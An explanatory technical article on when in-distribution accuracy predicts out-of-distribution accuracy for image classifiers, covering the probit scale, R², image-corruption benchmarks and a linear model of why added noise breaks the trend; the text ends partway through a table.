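# When in-distribution accuracy fails to predict out-of-distribution accuracy: image corruptions and tissue classification

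## What is the accuracy trend, and how is its strength measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of test pictures it assigns correctly. Developers usually train a classifier on part of their data and test it on the rest. This test measures in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In use, a classifier is also given pictures from other sources, such as a different camera, year or hospital. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a source that differs from the training data, and the difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift. These definitions don't require the two accuracies to be related. For example, a model could get much of its ID accuracy from a peculiarity of the training source and lose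 that accuracy on data from other sources.

Across many image datasets, ID and OOD accuracy are closely related. When researchers train hundreds of models on one source and plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points often fall on a common line. This pattern is the accuracy trend, also called "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a developer who picks the model with the best ID accuracy also gets the best, or nearly the best, OOD accuracy. The trend does not hold for images with added noise or tissue from a new hospital.

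### One point per model

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found the trend in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, while investigating whether a decade of testing on the same pictures had led developers to tune their models to those pictures. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. The new sets, now known as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, contain 2,000 and 10,000 images. Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones. Later models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old, whereas they should have gained less if tuning to the old test set had caused the losses.

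Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this observation more generally. They trained many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, the optimiser, the amount of training data and the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run). They tested every model on two sets, one from the training source and one from a shifted source. Then they plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. The experiment covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 test evaluations, and included older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests as well as modern neural networks.

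### The probit scale

The axes of these plots use a probit scale. Miller and colleagues passed each accuracy through the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a fraction p into the point on a bell curve with that fraction of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The step from 95% to 99% is 0.68 long, compared with 0.36 for the step from 90% to 95%, even though it covers fewer percentage points. The scale therefore stretches the regions near 0% and near 100%, where even a large cut in the number of errors adds only a few percentage points.

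A straight line on plain axes cannot be right over the whole range. Recht and colleagues fitted one to their CIFAR-10 results, in percentage points:

OOD accuracy = 1.69 × ID accuracy − 72.7

By this formula, a model with 40% ID accuracy would have an OOD accuracy below zero. The best model fell from 98.4% ID to 95.5% OOD, a loss of 2.9 points, while a random-features model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, a loss of 12.5 points. On the probit scale, both losses are 0.45. Recht and colleagues list seven representative CIFAR-10 models in their main results, and all seven have a probit loss between 0.42 and 0.47, so the steep line in percentage points is nearly a constant subtraction on the probit scale for these models.

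Why should the normal curve have this effect? Recht and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that a classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ). That probability is the chance that a standard normal variable Z falls below s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ falls below s. Since Z + τ is itself normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, the accuracy over the whole test set is

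accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

and its probit is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. Two test sets give two such functions of the same s. Eliminating s leaves a straight line between the two probit accuracies, with slope √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and every model loses the same amount, which is roughly the CIFAR-10.1 pattern.

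Recht and colleagues say that this model should not be taken as the true explanation. Miller and colleagues add that it is unclear what "difficulty" corresponds to in an image, and that the model gives no way to predict which shifts will produce a linear trend.

The probit scale is also less special than its derivation may suggest. For ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2 (a second rebuilding of the CIFAR-10 test set), Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect fit with both the probit and the logit, a similar transformation based on the logistic curve. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra fitted two line segments to the untransformed accuracies of 66 ImageNet models, with the break at the sixth least accurate model. This fitted practically as well as a single line on probit axes, and they suggest that the success of the probit fit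 may be partly due to chance. A common scale is still useful because it makes curvature visible. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared accuracies on different subpopulations of a dataset and found that the probit transformation made the relation linear when the data had no spurious correlations (features that predict the label in training but mislead elsewhere), but left it curved when the data had them.

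No such line can hold for every conceivable classifier. Miller and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which a trained model's answers are replaced with random guesses on a random share of the images. As that share grows, the ID and OOD accuracies move towards chance level along a path that is straight on linear axes but curved on probit axes. For example, a CIFAR-10 model with 95.9% ID and 89.7% OOD accuracy would score about 53% and 50% if it guessed half the time, whereas a constant probit loss of 0.45 would predict an OOD accuracy of about 35%. The trend is therefore an empirical regularity among models that people actually train. Miller and colleagues conjecture it specifically for models trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error on the training data.

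### How strong the strong cases are

The usual measure of the trend's strength is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy across models that is accounted for by a straight-line fit on ID accuracy. R² is 1 when every model lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts the models' OOD accuracy no better than their average OOD accuracy does. The values below come from Miller and colleagues and were calculated on the probit scale.

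| Training source | Shifted test source | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | new images, same collection procedure | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | a second rebuilding, other annotators | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | images taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | images taken from ImageNet, nine shared classes | 0.995 | 456 |
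| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | new images, same collection procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, later years | satellite images from 2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013 | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new textures | background of computer-rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | new camera locations | angle, lighting, background, animals | 0.881 | 66 |
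| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | angle, lighting, background, animals | 0.536 | 63 |

FMoW-WILDS is perhaps the most informative of these, because nobody designed it to resemble its training source. Models classify satellite images by land or building use, in 62 categories, and the shift comes from the several years between the training and test images. The fit was 0.98 or above whether Miller and colleagues measured average accuracy or accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

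Most differences between the models in these experiments did not affect the line. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied the size, regularisation and optimiser settings of three model families. They also tested neural networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. Each change moved models along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99 each time. A partly trained network therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained but weaker method with the same ID accuracy. A more recent benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025), gives similar evidence about model size. Larger models did better on its altered images, but within one family of image models (DeiT3) the advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for ID accuracy, leaving a correlation of −0.358 between size and OOD accuracy.

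Training on data from another source can move models off the line. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 images with no further training, and these models landed above the line of the CIFAR-10 models. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the task itself stayed on the original line for the satellite images but followed a different line for the wildlife cameras.

### A drop, a slope and a scatter

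Only the scatter of the points around the line in such a plot shows whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. Scatter is easy to confuse with two other features, how far the points lie below the diagonal and how steep the line is.

A model's distance below the diagonal is its drop in accuracy. The drop is large on ImageNet-V2, where the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the R² for this shift is 0.996, so the line predicts the drop almost exactly. Recht and colleagues also showed that the size of the drop can vary while the fit stays linear. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs. The sets differed in how readily human annotators had picked each picture as an example of its class. Average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on one set, −3.2 on another and +2.1 on the set with the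 most readily picked pictures, and all three plots showed a good linear fit.

A slope other than 1 means that the drop in accuracy from the old test set to the new one depends on how accurate the model is. In percentage points, the slopes were 1.69 for CIFAR-10.1 and 1.11 for ImageNet-V2, so a gain of one point on the old test set went with a gain of more than one on the new, and better models lost less accuracy. The slope also depends on the scale of the axes. The seven CIFAR-10 models that give a steep line in percentage points give a slope of almost exactly 1 on the probit scale. A steep or shallow line can still predict accuracy on the new test set as long as the points stay on it.

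Scatter means that models with equal ID accuracy have unequal OOD accuracy, so ID accuracy fails to predict OOD accuracy however the line is adjusted. Two other patterns also count as a breakdown. The first is curvature that remains on the probit scale, which makes a line fitted to weak models misleading about strong ones. The second is a reversed slope, where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, so a developer who picks the best model on familiar data picks a bad one for the new source. A reversed slope can have a high R², which is one reason to check the plot as well as R².

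### What R² depends on

*Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of shifts in tabular data, notes that researchers usually judge both the validity and the strength of the trend by R². But R² depends on which models are plotted, which weakens every comparison of R² between datasets.

Suppose that on the probit scale the OOD accuracies follow a line with slope b, that the ID accuracies have standard deviation s, and that the points deviate from the line with standard deviation r. The line then accounts for a variance of b²s² out of a total of b²s² + r², so that

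R² = b²s² / (b²s² + r²)

With a slope of 1 and a residual spread r of 0.1, R² is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, if the ID accuracies have a spread of 0.5. It falls to 0.50 with a spread of 0.1, and to 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.20, with a spread of 0.05. In percentages, for models centred on 90%, a spread of 0.5 means that typical models run from about 78% to 96%, and a spread of 0.05 means about 89% to 91%. The line predicts equally well in these two collections, with a typical error of about two percentage points either way where it predicts an OOD accuracy of 90%. Judged by R², however, the trend would seem strong in the wider collection and missing in the narrower one.

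A low R² among models of nearly equal ID accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a breakdown. Conversely, a high R² can hide a systematic misfit, since doubling both the spread of the models and their deviations from the line leaves R² unchanged. On plain axes, Mania and Sra's straight-line fit to their ImageNet models has an R² of 0.988, yet one model sits 4.4 percentage points off the line. R² also depends on the slope, so a nearly flat line gets a low R² even when the points lie close to it.

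Measurement error affects r. The wildlife-camera task has 182 classes, some so rare that the test set holds ten or fewer pictures of each. Miller and colleagues scored the task by macro F1, which averages over classes, weighting rare and common species equally, so the error bars are wide. The R² of 0.536 for models trained from scratch may therefore reflect imprecise scores as much as the shift.

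Miller and colleagues also propose a criterion that does not depend on spread. A shift has the "correlation property", to within α, if the OOD accuracy of every model in a given family lies within α of the value the curve predicts from its ID accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images, they conjecture that α is one percentage point for models trained by ERM. This is a much stronger claim than that R² is high, because a single model outside that margin would refute it. It is also hard to check on a small test set. With the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, the 95% confidence interval for a model that scores 89.7% runs from 88.3% to 91.0%. It is safest to read R² together with the range of ID accuracies and the size of the deviations in percentage points.

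### What the classical bounds promise

Learning theory had dealt with changes of source well before these experiments, in the form of domain adaptation bounds. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) writes out a standard one for problems with two classes:

OOD error ≤ ID error + d + λ

Here d is a divergence, which measures how different the two sources look to the kind of classifier in use. One can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the sources apart. The term λ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier of that kind can reach on the two sources. It is large when the sources need different labelling rules. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) say in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* that a meaningful bound needs both a term for the difference between the inputs and a term for the difference between the labelling rules.

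The bound sets a ceiling on OOD error. If d and λ are small, a model that makes few errors on familiar data will also make few on the new source. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) draws the same practical lesson from results of this type. If d is 0.20 and λ is 0.02, a model with 5% ID error has at most 27% OOD error, so its OOD accuracy may lie anywhere from 73% to 100%. A second model with 4% ID error has at most 26% OOD error, but it could still do far worse than the first on the new source. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that models keep their ranking, or that their accuracies fall along a line.

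A simpler, two-sided version of the bound limits the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy to some distance between the sources. On the scatter plot this is a band around the diagonal, and the band is narrow only if the two accuracies are nearly equal. In the ImageNet results, AlexNet lost 12.5 points, so any valid distance must be at least 12.5 points. For a ResNet-152, a deeper network with 78.3% ID accuracy, the band then allows any OOD accuracy from 65.8% to 90.8%. The measured value was 67.0%, and the line that Recht and colleagues fitted in percentage points gives 66.7%. Miller and colleagues stress that OOD accuracy was both highly predictable and well below ID accuracy, a combination that the bounds permit but do not predict. The bounds also permit a wide scatter of points within the same band.

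## Which image corruptions break the trend, and which keep it?

The wide scatter that the bounds permit appears when researchers add noise to test images, but nearly disappears when they add fog instead. Both are synthetic corruptions, which are computed changes to existing test images. The original images, their labels and the trained models stay the same, so comparing two corruptions isolates the effect of the change itself.

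### How researchers build the corrupted test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard collections of corrupted images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. CIFAR-10-C contains altered copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and ImageNet-C contains altered copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each corruption is a short program applied at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise adds a separate random value to every pixel, defocus blur spreads each pixel over its neighbours, and fog lays a smooth random haze over the picture.

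The main set has 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as JPEG compression). ImageNet-C uses them to produce 75 altered versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Developers can tune a method on four extra types and keep the main 15 for reporting results, as *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) does. CIFAR-10-C includes all 19 types.

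For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the results into one score, the mean corruption error. For each type c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as a reference:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The score is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. The division stops types that are hard for every model from dominating it. For CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually report a plain average of accuracy or error, which depends heavily on severity. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's average accuracy over the 15 types is 86.9% at the mildest severity and 56.5% at the strongest.

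### Results by corruption type

Miller and colleagues ran more evaluations on CIFAR-10-C than on any other dataset, nearly 40,000 across models and training checkpoints. They found a close linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for eight of the 19 corruption types, each with an R² of about 0.94 or more.

| Group | Types | Among the eight clean lines |
|---|---|---|
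| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | none |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom | defocus |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | all four |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelate, JPEG compression | elastic transform |
| Extra types | speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter, saturate | spatter, saturate |

Fog has an R² of 0.990 across 790 models. It also passed the same checks on settings, training length and training data as CIFAR-10.2, with an R² above 0.99. Brightness has an R² of 0.940 across 519 models, the lowest of the eight. A brightness change leaves shapes and textures intact, so how mild a corruption looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how closely the models' accuracies will fit a line.

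For several other types of corruption, Miller and colleagues found no linear trend, and Gaussian noise was among the worst cases. In a separate comparison, the R² was 0.44 for isotropic noise, which has equal variance in every pixel and no correlation between pixels, and 0.93 for noise whose covariance matched that of the images.

Judging by the table, weather effects seem to keep the trend and noise seems to break it. But Miller and colleagues chose their eight corruption types as examples of very clean fits, so a type they didn't list, such as motion blur, may still have a moderate trend.

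Prediction errors in percentage points show the contrast between fog and noise more directly than R² does. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) predicted each model's OOD accuracy from a line estimated without OOD labels, with an average error of 1.45 points for fog, 1.32 for snow and 0.41 for saturate. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to Gaussian noise. Their error was 12.0 points, and it fell to 2.3 after they adapted the models to the noisy images. The eightfold difference between fog and unadapted noise is too large to dismiss, although the two groups used different collections of models and a prediction can fail because the estimated line is wrong as well as because the points scatter.

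The models' ID accuracies span a narrow range, but this doesn't fully explain the low R² for noise. Kim and colleagues report that on shifts such as Gaussian noise, models with 92–95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from 10% to 50%. On the probit scale, the ID accuracies span 0.24 and the OOD accuracies span 1.28. If the models followed a line with slope 1 on this scale, their OOD accuracies would differ by only about eight percentage points around 30%, but they differ by 40. With ten classes, random guessing would also score 10%, so the worst of these models did no better than chance on the noisy images, despite being nearly as accurate as the others on clean ones.

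### Why does ImageNet-C look more regular?

Miller and colleagues also plotted ImageNet models on ImageNet-C and compared each corruption with its CIFAR-10-C counterpart. In their main text, they describe the trend as more linear on ImageNet-C for every corruption, but in their appendix they claim this only for "many". They had no explanation for the difference between the datasets. The weaker claim is safer, because Kim and colleagues list shot noise (which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in dim light) on ImageNet-C among the four weakest trends in their experiments, with an R² of at most 0.4. Using ImageNet therefore doesn't guarantee a linear trend, even for a corruption as similar to Gaussian noise as shot noise is.

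Several explanations are plausible, but none has been tested. The simplest is that the ImageNet models cover a wider range of ID accuracy. If the slope and the scatter stayed the same, tripling the spread of ID accuracies on the probit scale would raise an R² of 0.44 to 0.88. Spreads can easily differ this much. AlexNet and the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues are 0.79 apart on the probit scale, more than three times the 0.24 covered by the CIFAR-10 models of Kim and colleagues. The ImageNet testbed of Miller and colleagues also includes many ResNets that they kept weak by training them for less time or on less data. A difference in range would also explain the conflict over shot noise if Kim and colleagues used models with a narrower range of accuracy.

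Image size may also matter. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, while ImageNet models usually receive pictures 224 pixels wide. An object's outline therefore covers many more pixels in ImageNet, so a network can cancel more of the independent noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich set the noise levels separately for the two collections, so the larger pictures also receive stronger noise, which weakens this argument.

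Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Models that fail completely cluster at that level, which bends the plotted trend, and CIFAR-10 models reach it sooner. ImageNet also has over a million training photographs, against 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and may include more that are already grainy or blurred, in which case its models would have been trained on something like the corruption.

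Two experiments would distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could test the first explanation without training any models, by restricting both collections to the same range on the probit scale and recomputing the fits. They could also train ImageNet models on images shrunk to 32 pixels and add noise at the CIFAR-10-C levels.

### Three thousand similar transformers

Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about ImageNet. In a larger and more recent study, *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they conclude that ID accuracy is "not a very good indicator" of OOD accuracy. They tested 3,000 vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into squares and learn how the squares relate, on eight shifted datasets. These included the 15 main corruption types in ImageNet-C at all five severities.

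Ho and colleagues computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for each corruption separately and for each dataset as a whole. τ is the share of model pairs that ID and OOD accuracy rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because τ uses only the order, it doesn't require a linear relationship or a probit scale. The correlation with ID accuracy was highest on ImageNet-P, a set of mild perturbations, and relatively low on the other seven datasets, including ImageNet-C.

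They also tested selection by ID accuracy, dividing 1,000 of the architectures into 30 bands by number of parameters and taking the model with the highest ID accuracy in each band. These models were generally not the best on the shifted datasets. The number of parameters correlated more strongly with accuracy on clean ImageNet (τ = 0.46) than on ImageNet-C (τ = 0.27). A τ of 0.27 means that the larger of two models was more accurate in about 63% of pairs.

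These results are compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found, because the models are so alike. Ho and colleagues drew 1,000 architectures from each of three large networks, and ID accuracy varied by only 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points within the three groups. Around an accuracy of 81%, a range of 2.25 points is 0.08 on the probit scale, about a tenth of the distance from AlexNet to the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues. With 50,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for a model at 81.5% extends about 0.34 points either way, which makes it wider than the range of the narrowest group. All the models are tested on the same images, so their ranking is more reliable than that interval suggests, but near-ties should still produce a low τ.

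Ho and colleagues also report that the range of OOD accuracies widens as a corruption becomes more severe. Part of this widening would happen even if every model lay exactly on a line. On a line with slope 1 on probit axes, a range of 2.25 points at 81% becomes 3.3 points when OOD accuracy falls to 50%, because the same probit distance covers more percentage points near 50%. The average range for that group of models over all the shifts was 4.86 points, so the excess over 2.25 points is partly real scatter and partly an effect of the scale. The range was much larger on ImageNet-D, at 9.65 points. ImageNet-D is a set of generated pictures filtered to keep only the hard ones.

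The architectures also share weights, because Ho and colleagues trained each of the three large networks once and then cut the smaller ones out of it, whereas Miller and colleagues trained their models independently. Sharing weights could make the models more alike than separately trained ones, or introduce differences that separate training would remove. Ho and colleagues did train a few models separately. When they widened the internal representation of a standard transformer from 768 to 840 numbers, its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, rose from 41.6% to 48.3%. Adding layers instead lowered it to 37.8%. But they don't give the ID accuracies of these models, so we can't tell whether the wider model rose above a trend line or moved along it.

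The benchmark is most useful for a developer choosing between good models of one family. A linear trend that holds from AlexNet to the best modern network helps little with that choice, because its typical error may be larger than the differences between the candidates.

### Training that moves models off the line

A model can also leave the line because its developer prepared it for the corruption. The most direct method is augmentation, or randomly altering the training images. If the alteration resembles the test corruption, the corruption is no longer really a shift for that model. Training on noisy images can greatly raise accuracy on noisy test images while barely changing accuracy on clean ones, so the model moves almost straight up on the plot.

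Suppose ten models with ID accuracies near 94% score about 35% on noisy images, and ten others with the same ID accuracy score about 80% because they were trained with noise. If all twenty were plotted together, ID accuracy would seem not to predict accuracy on noisy images, even though each group might lie on its own line, as the pretrained models did on the wildlife photographs. Such a mixture is unlikely to have caused the scatter that Miller and colleagues found on noise, since their CIFAR-10 testbed consists mainly of standard architectures and older methods, but it is a risk in any collection of models downloaded from different developers.

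Adversarial training, which uses images altered by tiny changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible, has a similar effect. It usually lowers ID accuracy, which moves the model left on the plot, and often raises accuracy on noisy images. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared adversarial training with Gaussian noise augmentation on CIFAR-10-C. Both methods improved accuracy on noise and most kinds of blur, and both reduced it on fog and contrast changes. They explain this by spatial frequency. Both methods made models rely less on fine detail, which noise disturbs, and more on broad, gradual variation, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

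One model can therefore sit above the line for noise and below it for fog, so no single measure of robustness describes its position on both. The direction of the frequency effect may also depend on the shift. Ho and colleagues suggest that wider transformers do better on ImageNet-R because they learn more fine detail, the opposite of what helped on noise.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested whether these gains extend beyond synthetic corruptions. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including new photographs, video frames and synthetic changes. They measured each model's "effective robustness", which is how far its OOD accuracy exceeds what the trend among standard models predicts from its ID accuracy. Robustness to synthetic corruptions often carried over little or not at all to the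 natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main approach that improved effective robustness on natural shifts, but it was still far from closing the gap.

That finding covers the models available in 2020. Miller and colleagues later added two CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and both lay well above the line on all seven natural ImageNet shifts in their plots. When reading corruption scores, it still matters whether a gain is on synthetic or natural shifts. A developer who raises a model's CIFAR-10-C score with noise augmentation has shown that the model handles noise, but needs separate evidence that it can handle a new camera or a new hospital.

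### What an average over corruptions conceals

Most papers report one corruption score per model, and such a score can follow a clean line while one of its components follows none. Take 15 corruption types. On 14 of them OOD accuracy depends only on ID accuracy, and varies across models with a standard deviation of 5 points. On the fifteenth it is unrelated to ID accuracy and varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the average, the predictable part has a standard deviation of 14/15 × 5, or 4.67 points, and the unpredictable part has one of 10/15, or 0.67 points. The R² of the average is then

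4.67² / (4.67² + 0.67²) = 0.98

although the R² for the fifteenth type is 0. A developer who relied on the average could pick a model that is 20 points worse than expected on that one corruption.

The R² of the average falls further when several corruption types break the trend together. If the three noise types in the main set all lacked a trend, and a model that did badly on one did equally badly on the others, the R² of the average would fall to 0.80. If the three failed independently, their deviations would partly cancel and the R² would be 0.92. Readers could not tell from either value which corruptions were responsible.

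Averaging over severities can also hide differences between corruptions. In the data released by Ho and colleagues, one transformer with 81.5% ID accuracy averages 66.5% on fog and 63.9% on pixelation over the five severities, a gap of less than three points. At the strongest severity, the gap is 13 points, with 60.9% on fog and 47.8% on pixelation. Averaging correlations can hide differences too. Ho and colleagues obtain their single ImageNet-C correlation by averaging the values for the separate corruption types, and a moderate average could come from 15 moderate correlations or from strong correlations for some types and none for others.

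Pooling different corruptions in one plot can also mislead. Baek and colleagues predicted the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on every type and severity of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, and the predictions matched the true accuracies with an R² of 0.974. Most of the variation in such a plot comes from the difference between easy and hard corruptions. A method can predict that difference well and still fail to rank several models on Gaussian noise. Testing the ranking requires a separate plot for that corruption, with one point per model.

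## Why would added noise break the trend?

Gaussian noise is one of the easiest corruptions to describe mathematically, but it has one of the weakest trends on CIFAR-10-C. Miller and colleagues propose an explanation based on the data's covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. They argue that the trend holds when a shift rescales the whole covariance but can break when a shift changes its shape. Independent noise in every pixel changes the shape because photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. Their argument starts from a two-class model with a linear classifier, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

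### Two classes and a linear classifier

Suppose two classes are equally common, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is a list x of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Examples of the first class are normally distributed around a mean μ and examples of the second around −μ, with the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with a list of weights θ predicts +1 if the weighted sum θᵀx is positive and −1 if it is negative.

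The answer is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. A normal variable is positive with probability Φ(mean / standard deviation), so

ID accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖) )

The probit of the accuracy is therefore the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. This interpretation does not require any notion of image difficulty.

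Now let the source change. The new mean is μ′ = αμ + βΔ and the new standard deviation is σ′ = γσ. Here α stretches or shrinks the separation between the classes, γ changes the spread, and β sets how far the mean moves in a random direction Δ of length 1. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and the second is a classifier's deviation from it. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues bounds the deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

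| probit(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy) | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

The bound shrinks as 1/√d because θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is the component of Δ along a single direction. The squares of Δ's d components add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical component is about 1/√d.

Miller and colleagues simulated this model with d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. A typical deviation is then 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 1.4 percentage points near an accuracy of 80%. The 95% bound is 0.14 for one classifier and only 0.23 for a thousand at once, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Logistic and ridge regression fell on the predicted line, as did nearest neighbours and random forests, which are nonlinear and not covered by the theorem.

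The theorem gives a tight line only if the dimension d is high and the random displacement is small compared with the spread of the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), but with that d and the other settings unchanged, a typical deviation would still be 0.29. That is larger than the whole range of ID accuracies in the CIFAR-10 models of Kim and colleagues.

### Shifts that depend on the classifier

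The most important assumption is that Δ is independent of θ. Without it, the argument about a typical component of Δ fails. Any classifier computed from the training data alone meets this assumption, provided that the shift is random.

Extra training data can provide such information. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third source, whose mean was close to that of the shifted distribution, to the training sets of some simulated classifiers. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. Classifiers given the same number of extra examples fell roughly on their own line, much as the pretrained wildlife models did.

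An adversary who knows the classifier can do more damage with a much smaller shift. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues picked one classifier θ* and moved the mean directly against it, setting Δ = −0.03 · θ*/‖θ*‖. This shift is only 3% as long as the random one, but its component along θ* has size 0.03, while a random Δ typically has a component of 0.003 along any given classifier. The target falls 0.47 below the line on the probit scale. If its ID accuracy were 90%, its OOD accuracy would be 66.4% instead of the 81.5% on the line. Other classifiers lose less the further their weights point away from θ*, so the points scatter.

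A shift chosen to hurt one model can also hurt others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) derives the most damaging mean shift for one model built on random features, which are fixed random transformations of the input. That shift can have a large component along the true coefficients that generate the labels, in which case it also greatly increases the error of models built on other random features.

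Real image classifiers also depart from the linear trend under adversarial shifts. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks that are 91% accurate on unaltered images and about 65% accurate when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary networks score between 0% and 10% under this attack, despite similar or better ID accuracy. But the programs that make CIFAR-10-C generate noise independently of any model, so a shift's dependence on the model can't explain the scatter on Gaussian noise.

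### Noise on features of unequal variance

The model also assumes equal variance in every direction. Suppose instead that the data within each class have a general covariance matrix Σ. The spread of the weighted sum is then √(θᵀΣθ), and the probit of ID accuracy is θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ). Isotropic noise of variance v leaves the means alone and turns Σ into Σ + vI, where I is the identity matrix. For every classifier to lie on one line through the origin, noise must multiply the variance of the weighted sum by the same factor for all of them. That factor is

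θᵀ(Σ + vI)θ / θᵀΣθ = 1 + v‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ

This factor is the same for every θ only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise, the noise most harms classifiers that put large weights on features with little variance. If the noise instead has covariance cΣ, the factor is 1 + c for every classifier, and the trend is still a line, with slope 1/√(1 + c).

An example with two features shows how added noise can reverse the order of two classifiers' accuracies. Feature 1 has mean 1 and variance 1. Feature 2 has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, so its mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary. A classifier on feature 1 scores Φ(1), or 84.1%, and one on feature 2 scores Φ(2), or 97.7%. Adding noise of variance 1 doubles the variance of feature 1 but multiplies that of feature 2 by 101. The accuracies become Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%, and Φ(0.2/√1.01), or 57.9%, so the classifier on feature 1 is now more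 accurate. Noise matched to the covariance would double both variances and leave the order unchanged.

The table adds three classifiers that use both features.

| Classifier | Weights (feature 1 : feature 2) | ID accuracy | Isotropic noise | Covariance-matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, no penalty | 1 : 20 | 98.7% | 59.8% | 94.3% |
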